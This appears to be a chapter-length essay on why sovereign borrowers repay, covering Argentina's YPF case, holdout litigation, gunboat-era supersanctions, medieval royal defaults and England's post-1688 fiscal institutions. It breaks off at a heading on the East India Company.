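Argentina has so far paid nothing on the largest judgment an American court has ever made against a state. In 2012 it expropriated 51 per cent of YPF, the country's biggest oil company. YPF's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares as well, and Argentina made no offer. Two former minority shareholders, Petersen and Eton Park, sued in New York. Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, paid for the case.

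In 2023 Loretta Preska, a federal judge in New York, ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion. She later ordered it to hand over its YPF shares too, but the appeals court suspended that order, so nobody found out whether Argentina would have obeyed. On 27 March 2026 the appeals court reversed the judgment, two to one. MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) reports that the majority found that Argentine expropriation law rules out such claims and that a company's bylaws are not a contract that could give rise to these damages. In June the full court declined to rehear the case, and on 19 October Preska formally annulled her judgment.

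By then the plaintiffs had petitioned the US Supreme Court, filing on 30 September, the last day allowed, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026). Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December, and the court has not yet said whether it will take the case. It usually accepts about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term.

Argentina won this case because the American courts had to apply Argentine law, which Argentina writes. Immunity did not keep the case out of those courts, which heard it for years. NML's bonds, by contrast, were under New York law, so no Argentine statute could change what they meant in Griesa's court. A borrower's promise to appear before a foreign judge therefore protects lenders much less if the borrower's own law governs the contract.

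In mid-September Burford also filed a $14.4 billion claim against Argentina at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026) reports that the parties have not yet appointed the arbitrators and that such cases usually take five to ten years. ICSID arbitrators generally apply investment treaties, so Burford's defeat under Argentine law may not decide this claim. Companies have won 86 per cent of Argentina's concluded ICSID cases.

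If Burford won an award, it would again have to find a way to collect. In 2017 ICSID arbitrators ruled against Argentina over its expropriation of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. American courts have since ordered Argentina to pay $390 million, and this year they allowed the creditor, the fund Titan Consortium, to pursue Argentine assets. Nine years after the award, Argentina is still refusing to pay, and this week its lawyers were asking the US Supreme Court to review the ruling.

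### Lawsuits and debt relief

Many governments and officials think such suits do serious harm, because a country that cannot pay everyone needs its creditors to share the loss. Suppose it owes 1 to each of 100 lenders and can pay only 60 in total. If all accept 0.60, the country can recover. If one lender refuses, sues and collects the full 1, the others lose almost nothing. But if 20 do so, only 40 is left for the other 80, who get 0.50 each, and if 60 do so, the rest get nothing. The more likely holdouts are to win, the fewer lenders will accept the deal. The Kiel Institute's *Creditor Lawsuits Are Making Debt Crises More Difficult to Resolve* draws this conclusion from Schumacher and colleagues' figures.

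The poorest countries have the most to lose. Of the 158 disputes creditors brought, 47 were over the debts of countries in an international relief programme for poor, heavily indebted states. The claims against Liberia came to 41.6 per cent of its annual output. Paying the holdouts in full reduced debt relief for Greece, a far richer country, by €4.1 billion.

Defenders of the suits reply that lenders would offer less, or charge more, if governments could default without consequences. Several economists expect stronger creditor rights to help borrowers as a group, because governments would be less likely to borrow too much or to default when they could pay. The higher price of foreign-law bonds is evidence for part of this argument. Some of the hedge funds' profits may also reach the original lenders, because a fund that can sue will pay more for a defaulted bond.

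Against this, the economists Patrick Bolton and Olivier Jeanne argue that strong enforcement can make debt too hard to restructure, even when judged from before the loan is made. Schumacher and colleagues measured what happens after a default, but not how much lending the threat of lawsuits makes possible, so they leave open whether stronger enforcement does more good than harm overall. Both sides in Argentina's case cited their work in briefs to the American courts. The French and American governments cited it in support of Argentina.

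The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because most of the harm comes from small groups of holdouts, and a contract can deal with those. A collective action clause lets a large majority of bondholders, often 75 per cent, accept a settlement that binds the rest. In 2016 the IMF found that three quarters of new emerging-market bonds had a stronger version, which pools votes across several bonds so that a fund cannot block a deal by buying up one of them. Creditors who act together can still sue. In 2012 Belize, whose bond had a collective action clause, asked to cut its debt by 45 per cent. A committee holding about 60 per cent of the debt rejected two offers and hired a lawyer, and Belize settled for a 10 per cent cut without a lawsuit.

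The states where the courts sit can also restrict the lawsuits. In 2010 Britain barred suits against poor countries that were receiving official debt relief, and Belgium has passed laws that make such suits harder. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States wanted the country to recover, so it had the UN Security Council protect Iraqi assets from creditors, even though their claims were valid. The American government similarly decided, years later, when PDVSA's bondholders could take their shares in Citgo.

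## Armed force and foreign control of revenues

Before American and British courts let them sue in the 1970s, the creditors of a defaulting state could do little except ask their own governments for help. Those governments usually declined, but some sent warships, and others put foreign officials in charge of the debtor's customs houses. They could do this because they had the stronger army or navy. The Italian and Jewish lenders who financed medieval kings had no such force to protect them, and the kings seized their property and imprisoned some of them.

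### How often creditors' governments stepped in

*Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) examines 43 sovereign defaults from 1870 to 1913, when Britain was the main lender, followed by France and Germany. The paper defines a "supersanction" as a creditor country's use of military pressure or political control of the debtor's finances in response to a default. The creditor governments were militarily stronger than the debtors, certainly at sea.

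Supersanctions followed 12 of the 43 defaults, or 28 per cent, and those 12 defaults accounted for about 40 per cent of the defaulted debt. Only Venezuela was blockaded, while Costa Rica, Guatemala and Nicaragua gave way to threats. The other eight (Egypt, Greece, Liberia, Morocco, the Dominican Republic, Serbia, Tunis and the Ottoman Empire) had to let foreigners collect or supervise some of their revenue.

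The borrower in the earlier example gained 100 by defaulting and lost future dealings worth 72. To make it repay, the threat of force had to add at least 28 to the expected cost of default. If the borrower put the chance of a supersanction at 28 per cent, it would repay only if the sanction would cost it at least 100. Losing control of the customs could easily cost a government that much, but the threat would do little to deter a borrower that thought itself too unimportant for anyone to send a fleet.

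### Yields and later defaults

Mitchener and Weidenmier found bond yields for seven of the twelve countries. The figures below are percentage points above the yield on British government bonds.

| Country | Before the supersanction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Greece | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| Guatemala | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Nicaragua | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Ottoman Empire | 6.9 | 1.8 |
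| Venezuela | 16.3 | 2.8 |

The average fell from about 13.5 points to about 5. Investors were growing less worried about risky borrowers in general, so Mitchener and Weidenmier also compared each country with Chile, which had paid its debts faithfully. Relative to Chile, the average fall was about 7.6 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of force. The "before" column includes years when the countries were in default and their bonds were very cheap. Any settlement would have raised the price, even one reached without force.

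Prices of newly issued bonds are better evidence, because a government in default can rarely sell any. Mitchener and Weidenmier calculated the yearly risk of default at which an investor would expect to earn the same from each new bond as from a British one. Suppose a new bond yields 7 per cent a year and British bonds yield 3. If p is the yearly chance that the investor loses everything, the expected returns are equal when 7(1 − p) − 100p = 3, which makes p about 3.7 per cent. On this measure the risk fell from 4.4 to 0.6 per cent for Egypt, from 4.9 to 1.7 for the Ottoman Empire and from 3.1 to 1.1 for Greece. It rose slightly for Nicaragua, which had just fought a war. The comparison covers only 42 bond issues by five countries.

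The countries in the study were in default 47 per cent of the time before the supersanctions and almost never afterwards. For those under foreign financial control, this result is close to automatic, because the creditors' agents collected the taxes themselves, as Genoa's Casa di San Giorgio had done. Control by private creditors worked less well. Six other countries handed them railways or land. Peru, for example, gave its bondholders five million acres of land, and the state railways for 66 years. Three of the six countries defaulted again within a decade.

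Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that nobody can know what these countries would have done without intervention, but they think reform would have been unlikely because most had defaulted repeatedly.

### Tomz's objection

Tomz, looking at the same period, argues instead that governments repaid to protect their reputations. He used data on military disputes between states to test whether creditors' governments attacked or threatened countries because they had defaulted, and concluded that on the whole they did not. When those governments did use force, they usually had other grievances against the debtor, such as attacks on their citizens or damage to foreign property in a civil war.

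The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Mitchener and Weidenmier begin with defaults and count foreign financial control as well as armed force. Most of their cases involve financial control, which was often set up by treaty or decree. Tomz asks whether defaulters were more likely to face military force than countries that paid. His comparison could fail to detect the effect of three threats, a blockade and the British invasion of Egypt, because strong states also bullied weak ones for many other reasons.

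Scholars also disagree about why creditor governments intervened. Mitchener and Weidenmier accept that these governments acted selectively, typically where the debtor had strategic or military importance. Historians still argue about why Britain occupied Egypt. Some point to the violence against Europeans in Alexandria, while Niall Ferguson notes that the prime minister, William Gladstone, had a large personal investment in Egyptian bonds. Greece came under foreign control of its revenues as part of the peace settlement after it lost a war to the Ottomans in 1897. Tunis and Morocco both became French protectorates.

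A strong state's motive for intervening matters for deterrence. The threat of losing territory, like the threat of losing collateral, gives a debtor a reason to pay only if paying makes the loss less likely. If France was going to take Tunis anyway, paying the bondholders would not have saved Tunis. But a default that gave a strong state its excuse to intervene harmed the debtor, whatever the state's real motive.

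A third disagreement concerns why Lindert and Morton found that past defaulters paid little extra interest. On Tomz's theory, investors had expected some of the defaults. Mitchener and Weidenmier argue that the earlier researchers averaged the years before and after supersanctions, mixing very risky bonds with ones that foreign officials were protecting. They also cite Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer, who found that a year after a settlement the penalty for having defaulted was only 0.9 percentage points. That was usually much less than the government had saved by defaulting.

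Tomz probably has the better explanation of why most governments paid most of the time, since 31 of the 43 defaults brought no supersanction. But Mitchener and Weidenmier make a good case that debtors usually paid once a stronger state had intervened.

### Collecting another country's taxes

Egypt's foreign debt grew fourfold in less than twenty years under its ruler Ismail, who spent much of the money on bridges, canals and the rebuilding of Cairo. When he defaulted in 1876, his European creditors obtained a commission, the Caisse de la Dette, which received certain revenues, including customs duties and the taxes of four provinces, directly from the officials who collected them. A law of 1880 set aside roughly half of Egypt's revenue for the debt. Egyptians resented the foreign controllers, and a nationalist movement in the army took power until British troops defeated it in 1882.

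Britain then ran Egypt's finances, although Egypt kept its own ruler and formally remained part of the Ottoman Empire. Egypt's debt had been ten times its yearly tax revenue. Nearly a decade after a settlement in 1883, it was five times yearly revenue, and Egypt could borrow at about half the interest rate it had paid before. Mitchener and Weidenmier count this as a success for Egypt's credit, but the Egyptian assembly lost much of its power over spending.

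The Ottoman government kept its army and its independence, but gave up some of its taxes. In December 1881 it agreed to a settlement that cut its debt by roughly half and created a Public Debt Administration, run by a council of bondholders' representatives with the backing of their governments. The Administration collected the income from salt and tobacco and the taxes on stamps, spirits, fish and silk. By the eve of the First World War it was collecting more than a quarter of the state's revenue and employing more people than the finance ministry. The settlement was an Ottoman decree, but the sultan could hardly have repealed it without a confrontation with the European powers.

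In the Dominican Republic, foreign control started as a private business. An American firm, the San Domingo Improvement Company, bought defaulted bonds in 1893 and took over managing the country's debts. It stopped paying the European bondholders in 1897. The president was assassinated two years later, and civil war followed.

In 1905 the United States took charge of the Dominican Republic's customs houses, which supplied most of the government's income. An American receiver gave 45 per cent of the takings to the Dominican government and set aside the other 55 per cent in a New York bank for creditors. President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress that the government was getting more from its 45 per cent than it had previously got from the whole, which would mean that collections had more than doubled. Roosevelt was defending his own policy, but the claim is plausible because the customs houses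 had been corrupt and rebels had often captured them to pay for their revolts.

Trade also fell under foreign control, by more than 40 per cent in Egypt and about 20 per cent in Greece, according to Mitchener and Weidenmier's estimates. They found no such fall after ordinary defaults. They suggest that trade fell because rulers could no longer borrow to buy foreign luxuries, and because merchants smuggled more once customs officers became efficient.

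### Venezuela and the limits on force

Venezuela stopped paying its foreign debt during a civil war that began in 1898 and destroyed much foreign property. President Cipriano Castro refused to answer the foreign claimants. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded the ports of La Guaira and Puerto Cabello and seized customs houses, and German ships later shelled the fort at San Carlos. Castro yielded in February 1903 and agreed to arbitration and gradual repayment. Venezuela set aside 30 per cent of the two ports' customs receipts for foreign claims.

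Citizens of other countries, including the United States, also had claims on that money. The three blockading powers argued that they should come first, and in February 1904 an arbitration tribunal at The Hague agreed. In Mitchener and Weidenmier's account, the case for the award was that the three had paid for an expedition that benefited every creditor. Putting them first rewarded them for sending ships, which dealt with the free-rider problem that weakens boycotts. Critics complained that the award gave governments a reason to send ships sooner next time.

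Roosevelt did not want European fleets near the canal he was about to build in Panama. In December 1904 he announced that the United States would itself intervene in the region if a country failed to keep order and pay its debts, a policy that became known as the Roosevelt Corollary. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, found that the price of government bonds in the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 per cent in the following year. They attribute the debt settlements that followed mainly to gunboats and the threat of lost sovereignty. The announcement alone was not enough in Costa Rica, which remained in default until the United States threatened to take over its customs houses in 1911.

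In December 1902, while the blockade was still on, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, argued in a note to Washington that no European power should use force or occupy territory in the Americas to collect a public debt. He reasoned that lenders know they are dealing with a sovereign and take the risk into account when they set their terms.

The Hague peace conference of 1907 adopted a weaker version of the Drago doctrine, proposed by the American delegate Horace Porter. Governments that joined the convention promised not to use armed force to recover contract debts owed to their citizens. The promise lapsed if the debtor refused an offer of arbitration, blocked an agreement on its terms or failed to comply with the award. A weak debtor could therefore insist on arbitration before its creditors' governments used force. Argentina signed with the reservation that bonds should never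 lead to military action.

The convention did not end the practice. Four of Mitchener and Weidenmier's twelve supersanctions date from 1911 to 1913. The political scientist Sharman argues that the practice disappeared later in the twentieth century because states came to regard violence over debt and trade as illegitimate. No creditor country sent a fleet when most Latin American governments defaulted in the 1930s.

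### Edward III and the Florentine banks

Edward III of England, by contrast, was stronger than his lenders, the Bardi and the Peruzzi of Florence, the largest merchant banks in Europe. He outmatched them in law and in arms because their agents, wool and warehouses were in his kingdom. A lender with property in the borrower's country gives the borrower leverage, because the borrower can seize it.

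The banks lent heavily after war with France broke out in 1337. Edward promised them the income from taxes and customs, the right to export wool, and large gifts for their trouble. According to Russell (1918), in *The societies of the Bardi and the Peruzzi and their dealings*, he also agreed to pay another Italian firm 3.5 per cent a month on an overdue debt, or about 42 per cent a year.

The Bardi and Peruzzi apparently asked for an audit of their accounts, hoping to be paid. The king's commissioners spent most of 1343 on it and disputed what the banks said they were owed. By 1345 members of both firms had been in the Fleet prison or the Tower of London. An account drawn up that April credited the Bardi with £50,493 for about a year and a half, a fifth of which was a promised gift. In November, after both firms had collapsed, the Bardi nevertheless acknowledged that they owed the king £18,000,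 though he admitted that he owed them more.

Edward III never formally repudiated his debts to the Bardi and Peruzzi, although the traditional story is that he bankrupted them by refusing to pay. His officials cut the debts down, and he then failed to pay what remained. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani put the firms' English losses at 1.5 million florins, but Hunt argues in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi* that they never had the resources to lend on that scale. The Peruzzi, for example, earned an average of only about 13,000 florins a year between 1300 and 1324. The historian Armando Sapori had already arrived at a much lower total of 594,000 florins. Hunt also suggests that the banks may have recovered some of their money in ways the royal accounts do not record.

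Russell, too, thought Edward was only one cause of the collapse. France had arrested the banks' agents in 1337 and made them lend to its own king. Depositors in Naples withdrew their money in 1341, and the king of Naples did not repay the 100,000 florins he owed each firm. A Florentine crowd burned the Bardi palaces in 1343. Edward did default, but that does not prove that a king could ruin a sound bank at will.

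### Philip IV and the Templars

The Knights Templar were a military order that also ran a bank, and they kept the French royal treasury at their house in Paris. They answered only to the pope, so the king had no legal authority over them. On 13 October 1307 Philip IV nevertheless had the Templars in France arrested on charges of heresy. Pope Clement V dissolved the order in 1312.

The Templars had soldiers, but most were in Cyprus, and the members in France were largely administrators and farm managers. The pope transferred the order's property to another order, the Hospitallers, who had to pay Philip 200,000 livres to settle his claims. Historians disagree about how far money motivated the arrests, since Philip may have believed some of the charges. He certainly needed money, and the year before the arrests he had expelled the Jews from France and seized their property.

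### Why kings robbed some lenders and repaid others

Medieval kings sometimes protected their lenders and sometimes seized their wealth. *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch 1986) explains these choices without assuming that either side was irrational. It treats the relationship as a self-enforcing bargain in Telser's sense. On this account, a king can take a group's wealth only once, and he then loses whatever the group would have done for him in future. He therefore protects lenders while their future services are worth more to him than the wealth he could seize, and turns on them when they no longer are.

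Jewish lenders in England probably had no more than £6,000 between them by 1274, while Italian merchants were buying more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year late in the century. When Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290, the Italians could do much more for him than Jewish lenders could. His main bankers were the Ricciardi of Lucca. VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I* recounts that they also enjoyed royal favour in their other business and profited from managing papal taxes. Edward seized their assets in 1294, when war with France broke out and they could not raise the money he needed.

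Edward III's conduct fits the theory too. When he ordered the arrest of foreign merchants in 1337, he exempted the Bardi and Peruzzi. Two years later he cancelled most of the payments he had promised from his revenues, but not those to the two banks. Hunt notes that Edward at least twice told his tax collectors to repay the Bardi quickly because the bank had promised to lend him the money again. The audit and the imprisonment came after the banks had run short of money to lend.

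Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, objects that this explanation cannot be complete. He reads Veitch as saying that a king won't repudiate his debts as long as he expects to borrow more than he pays in interest. But no lender can go on forever lending more than he gets back, so the king will repudiate when the debt peaks, and the lending unravels as in Bulow and Rogoff's theorem.

Barzel argues that Jewish lenders in England lent mostly to the king's subjects, and that the king taxed the lenders. By one estimate, they supplied about a seventh of royal revenue in the later twelfth century. The king could have seized the borrowers' promissory notes, but the Church forbade Christians to charge interest, so he could not have continued the lending business himself.

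Suppose the lenders have 100 out on loan and the king takes 15 a year in tax. At a discount factor of 0.9, future taxes are worth 135 to him, so he leaves the lenders alone. If Italian competitors arrive and he can get only 10 a year, future taxes are worth 90, and he does better to seize the 100. He also does better to seize it if a war makes him impatient and his discount factor falls to 0.8, because 15 a year is then worth only 60.

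The history broadly matches Barzel's model. English kings protected Jewish lenders and, from the 1190s, kept an official register of their loans. During the thirteenth century, as Italian lenders became prominent, Henry III taxed the Jewish community so heavily that it had little left by the time of the expulsion. Religious hostility was also increasing, and the model cannot separate its effect from that of the king's finances.

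In both accounts a lender is safe only while the king expects to gain from him, and a lender whose wealth is within the king's reach is a more tempting target. A supplier may do better if he can withhold something the borrower badly needs. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier 2004) describes how gun contractors stopped selling to the Confederacy on credit during the American Civil War. The Confederacy issued bonds in England largely to pay the contractors' overdue bills, and it was still paying bondholders in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2 per cent of its spending, so the threat of losing arms supplies supported very little lending.

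### Finding a stronger ally

Force against debtors succeeded only when the debtor was weak. A lender weaker than the borrower can use force only by enlisting someone stronger, as the bondholders of 1902 did with three navies. The Florentine banks had no such ally. Their city ruled less land than the county of York, and its best hope of military help was the king of Naples, who also owed the banks money. The pope protested at the Templars' arrests but had no army that could make Philip release them.

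Even a lender whose government is strong enough to force repayment has to persuade it to act. Britain's Foreign Office generally preferred not to intervene for bondholders, partly because a promise of rescue would have encouraged reckless lending. In the 1860s Barings, then the world's largest provider of trade credit, asked the British government to make Guatemala pay a debt that had been in default for years, but the government refused.

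An ally that acts may stay for its own reasons. British troops stayed in Egypt until 1956, long after the bondholders' dispute with Ismail had ceased to matter. Guatemala's creditors waited until 1913 for Britain to threaten to send gunboats. Guatemala then settled, but by that time the creditors were trying to collect on a later default.

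## Dividing power inside the borrowing state

A lender with no navy to back him may still have an ally inside the borrowing state who can stop the ruler from defaulting. London's goldsmith bankers, who lent Charles II much of the money the public had deposited with them, had no such ally in 1672. They had no soldiers, and the king's own courts could not give him orders.

### The Stop of the Exchequer

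Charles spent more than Parliament would grant him. His departments made up the difference by selling claims on future taxes to bankers, who earned 8 to 10 per cent a year or more on them. By the end of 1671 he had promised away so much of his income that he could not pay for the fleet he was preparing against the Dutch, and the bankers refused to lend him more. On 2 January 1672 he suspended payment on most of their claims for a year and spent the money on the fleet. The suspended debt was about £1.2 million, roughly a year's ordinary revenue.

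Historians call this the Stop of the Exchequer. Parliament twice declined to provide money for the debt, and the one-year suspension became permanent. Milevsky writes in *Exploring Economic History* that most of the bankers went bankrupt and many of the prominent ones went to debtors' prison.

Charles had promised 6 per cent interest in the meantime, and British History Online's *Calendar of Treasury Books, Volume 4, 1672-1675* (1909) defends his record. He arranged the first two years' interest in 1674. In 1677 he gave the bankers annuities from the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, and added compound interest for the delay. Accounts in British History Online show that he also kept repaying private lenders who were not bankers. But the bankers received only 56 per cent of the interest due between 1680 and 1685, and 21 per cent over the next three years, under Charles's brother James II.

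### The bankers' lawsuit

Parliament replaced James with William III and Mary II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. It then assigned the bankers' share of the excise to lenders financing a new war with France, and interest payments to the bankers stopped altogether.

They sued, although nobody could bring an ordinary lawsuit against the king in his own courts. Getzler (2025), in *Monstrans de droit, Petition of Right, and Liability for Crown Debt*, explains that a subject could present a petition of right, which asked the king to let a court hear the claim as if it were against a private person. The king usually agreed, but he could refuse if he saw good policy reasons to, so the debtor controlled whether the claim was heard.

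The bankers took their claim directly to the Court of Exchequer, which dealt with royal revenue, instead of filing a petition of right. They won in 1692, but in 1696 the judge John Somers reversed the decision on appeal, holding that they should have used the petition. The House of Lords ruled for the bankers in January 1700, but the order for payment covered only excise revenue that Parliament had not assigned to something else. The House of Commons then assigned all of that revenue to current spending.

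In 1701 Parliament granted the creditors 3 per cent a year, half the original rate, starting in December 1705. It gave them nothing for the missed payments. Between April 1680 and December 1705 they received less than four years' worth of interest, nearly all of it before the Revolution. Parliament therefore paid these creditors less reliably than Charles had, which fits poorly with the best-known theory of why English government debt became safe.

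### North and Weingast's argument

That theory comes from North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). They accept that a king has reason to protect his reputation with lenders, but argue that this doesn't restrain him in a major war, when he needs money most and may lose his throne before he can borrow again. In the condition set out earlier, δ falls just as G rises.

England's early Stuart kings broke the terms of their loans even in peacetime. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. The crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 without the lenders' agreement, and did not repay the loan until 1628. These kings could also dismiss judges who ruled against them, and they dismissed two chief justices for doing so.

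North and Weingast argue that the Revolution took away the king's power to act like this. Only Parliament could now grant new taxes, and the king's own income was too small to govern on. Parliament could also veto his spending and audit his accounts. For each new long-term loan, it passed a law setting aside a particular tax to pay the interest, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay. In return, Parliament voted him enough money to govern and to fight France, which removed much of his motive for cheating lenders.

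Judges now kept their posts during good behaviour, and only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament could remove them. A judge could therefore rule against the crown without risking his job. The bankers' case suggests that this protection restrained the king much more than Parliament, which could respond to a judgment by redirecting the money.

The Bank of England, founded in 1694, gave lenders some power of their own. Its first shareholders were the subscribers to a £1.2 million loan to the government. The Bank could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent, and it managed the government's loan accounts. It relied on the government's interest payments to meet its own obligations. If the government had missed those payments, the Bank would have had to stop paying out, and the government would have found it hard to use the money it was still borrowing.

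The threat of removing the king backed these arrangements. Parliament's side had overthrown Charles I in the 1640s and James II in 1688, so later kings had good reason to take the threat seriously. North and Weingast think the crown would probably have won the earlier struggle if it had had a standing army.

They also ask why Parliament did not take the king's place and rob the lenders itself. They answer that Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. It could also spend money only on purposes the crown proposed, so neither Parliament nor the crown could easily act alone, and independent courts constrained both.

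### Debt and interest after 1688

North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could borrow. The interest rates from 1693 onwards are for individual long-term loans.

| Period | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6 to 30 per cent, on short-term loans |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14 per cent (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 per cent |
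| 1707–10 | £21.4 million (1710) | 6.25 per cent (1707) |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5 per cent (1721) |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3 per cent (1731) |

The debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national output in 1688 to about 40 per cent by 1697. The 1688 figure is probably too low, since the crown owed about £1.3 million to the goldsmith bankers alone. Even if the true figure was twice as high, the debt still grew eightfold.

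In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) looked at the interest on this borrowing and came to a different conclusion. Rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. They moved with Dutch rates, which an English constitution could hardly explain. Britain also paid no less than European states that gave property owners weaker protection. In an earlier paper, also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders charged for the risk of not being repaid, even rose in the decades after 1688. Gregory Clark, cited in Sussman's *Financial Developments in London*, found that the Revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital in general.

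These findings make it hard to argue that lenders quickly rewarded the new constitution with cheap loans. North and Weingast's own figures include a loan at 8 per cent in 1698, ten years after the Revolution. But the interest rate alone is an incomplete test, because the government was borrowing so much more. A government that once struggled to raise £1 million and could now owe £17 million at a similar rate had clearly gained lenders' confidence. Some of that confidence came from higher taxes, which made the government better able to pay. The higher taxes support North and Weingast indirectly, since Parliament was more willing to vote taxes once it controlled how the king spent them.

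Debt from the Stop of the Exchequer allows a cleaner comparison, because investors traded the same claims before and after 1688. *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019) calculates their current yield, which is a year's interest divided by the market price. A claim paying 3 a year yields 10 per cent if it sells for 30 and 6 per cent if it sells for 50, so the yield falls when more confident buyers pay more. After Parliament authorised payment again, the yield fell below its level when Charles II was paying interest, and soon approached the return on other investments. Investors apparently trusted Parliament's promise more than the king's, even after years without interest. However, they showed this confidence only once Parliament had made that promise, so the constitutional change had not been enough by itself.

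### Whose parliament it was

To explain the delay, the political scientist David Stasavage argues that a parliament protects lenders only when they or their allies have influence in it. A parliament that can stop a king from defaulting can still vote for a default.

Suppose a government owes 100 and could save taxpayers that amount by defaulting. A landowner who pays 1 per cent of the taxes and owns no government debt gains 1 if the government defaults. A merchant who pays the same tax but holds 3 per cent of the debt loses 2 overall. If most members of parliament are like the landowner, giving parliament a veto does not protect the merchant. He is safer if his party also includes landowners who will vote to pay the debt because they need his support on other questions, such as religion or the succession to the throne.

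English politics was divided roughly between two main parties, the Whigs, who drew support from merchants and financiers, and the Tories, many of whom were landowners who resented paying taxes to service the debt. North and Weingast describe Parliament as representing wealth holders and the Bank as a strong instrument of the Whigs, so their account already contains much of Stasavage's point. They disagree with Stasavage over how much the formal rules would have achieved if the majority in Parliament had been hostile to lenders.

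Lenders also became easier to organise. Quinn (2008), in *Securitization of Sovereign Debt*, found that by 1720 the Bank of England, the South Sea Company and the East India Company held 80 per cent of the national debt. The government offered privileges to these companies and restructured its debt through them. Three large creditors could bargain much more effectively than thousands of separate bondholders, although they depended on Parliament for their privileges.

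North and Weingast therefore seem right that the king's loss of control allowed the state to borrow far more. But their critics are right that borrowing stayed expensive for decades despite the constitution, and that a veto does little to protect lenders if its holders would gain from a default.

### Supporters who can remove the ruler

In England it took a revolution to divide power, but a ruler may have reasons to accept limits voluntarily. He needs people to fight for him to win power, but he can usually reward them only after he has won, when he no longer needs most of them. Myerson (2008) models this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*.

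In the model, a ruler receives the state's income until a challenger arrives, and must then win a battle to keep it. The side with more supporters is more likely to win. Supporters will fight only if the pay they expect after a victory justifies the cost of fighting and the risk of defeat.

In Myerson's example, the state's income is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each side brings 30 supporters, so each has an even chance of winning. At those odds, each supporter needs pay of 2.5 a year, or 75 for all 30, which leaves the ruler 15.

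Once he has won, if he pays his supporters, he keeps 15 a year, which has a present value of 100 after allowing for the risk that he loses a later battle. If he cheats them, nobody will fight for him when the next challenger arrives, but until then he keeps the whole 90 a year, which has a present value of 360. The threat to desert him later is therefore too weak to make him pay. His supporters can foresee this, so they won't fight for him.

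Now suppose they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them. Cheating is then worth nothing to him and paying is worth 100, so he pays. Before his first battle, which he has an even chance of winning, his prospects are worth 50. If his supporters could not depose him, he would have no army, and his prospects would be worth nothing. He therefore gains by giving them the power to remove him, much as Schelling's corporation gains from the right to be sued.

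Myerson calls a group of supporters with this power a strong court. Its members need to be able to talk to one another, because a ruler can cheat his supporters one at a time if each knows only about his own treatment. In the example, such a ruler could not raise any force against rivals who had more than about 12 supporters. The members also need a say in whom the ruler recruits. If he can freely replace them, he has no reason to pay them, just as Edward I had little reason to protect Jewish lenders once he had Italian ones.

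Myerson notes that a ruler may be able to cheat people his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Lenders outside the court are therefore safe only if courtiers would treat a default as a sign that the ruler might cheat them next. Charles II's supporters evidently did not see the Stop of the Exchequer that way, or did not mind enough to act.

Some rulers have also abused their own courtiers and survived. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin made people too suspicious of one another to act together. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions, in which the ruler's early supporters misjudged what he would do. This may be true, but it does little to help supporters who discover their mistake after he has taken power, when he may be able to rule by fear.

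### A power the ruler cannot take back cheaply

North and Weingast's history and Myerson's model both suggest that a ruler's bargain holds only if those who would lose from a breach have a power that he cannot take back without losing much. In the earlier formula, K is then the smaller of what the ruler would lose if they used that power and what he would lose by taking it back first.

A king in the earlier borrower's position repays only if K, the cost to him of defaulting, is at least 28. Suppose a parliament could cost him 200 by refusing him taxes. If he can avoid this by filling parliament with his own supporters at a cost of 10, K is only 10, and he defaults. If he could avoid it only by fighting a civil war that would cost him 150, K is 150, and he repays.

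The later Stuarts nearly found an easy way to take power back from Parliament. In the 1680s the crown issued new charters to many of the boroughs that elected members of the Commons, which let it disenfranchise its opponents. North and Weingast report that of the 104 members these boroughs returned, only one was a Whig. James II then turned on his own supporters, and they joined the opposition that removed him. After that, taking power back became much harder. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and he could not pay for one without the taxes it granted.

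Modern dictatorships often have parties, councils and constitutions that appear to limit the leader. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that such institutions constrain him only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces his control over power and resources. By this test, a council that he can dismiss at will does not constrain him, and a limit that an AI placed on itself and could remove on its own would not constrain the AI.

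Parliament's treatment of its creditors also fits the condition. In the 1690s it could take the goldsmith bankers' excise revenue with little harm to itself, because the bankers were mostly ruined and it did not need another loan from them. But it needed the Bank of England's shareholders, who could refuse to lend for the next campaign against France, and it kept up the payments the Bank depended on.

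## How Parliament held the East India Company

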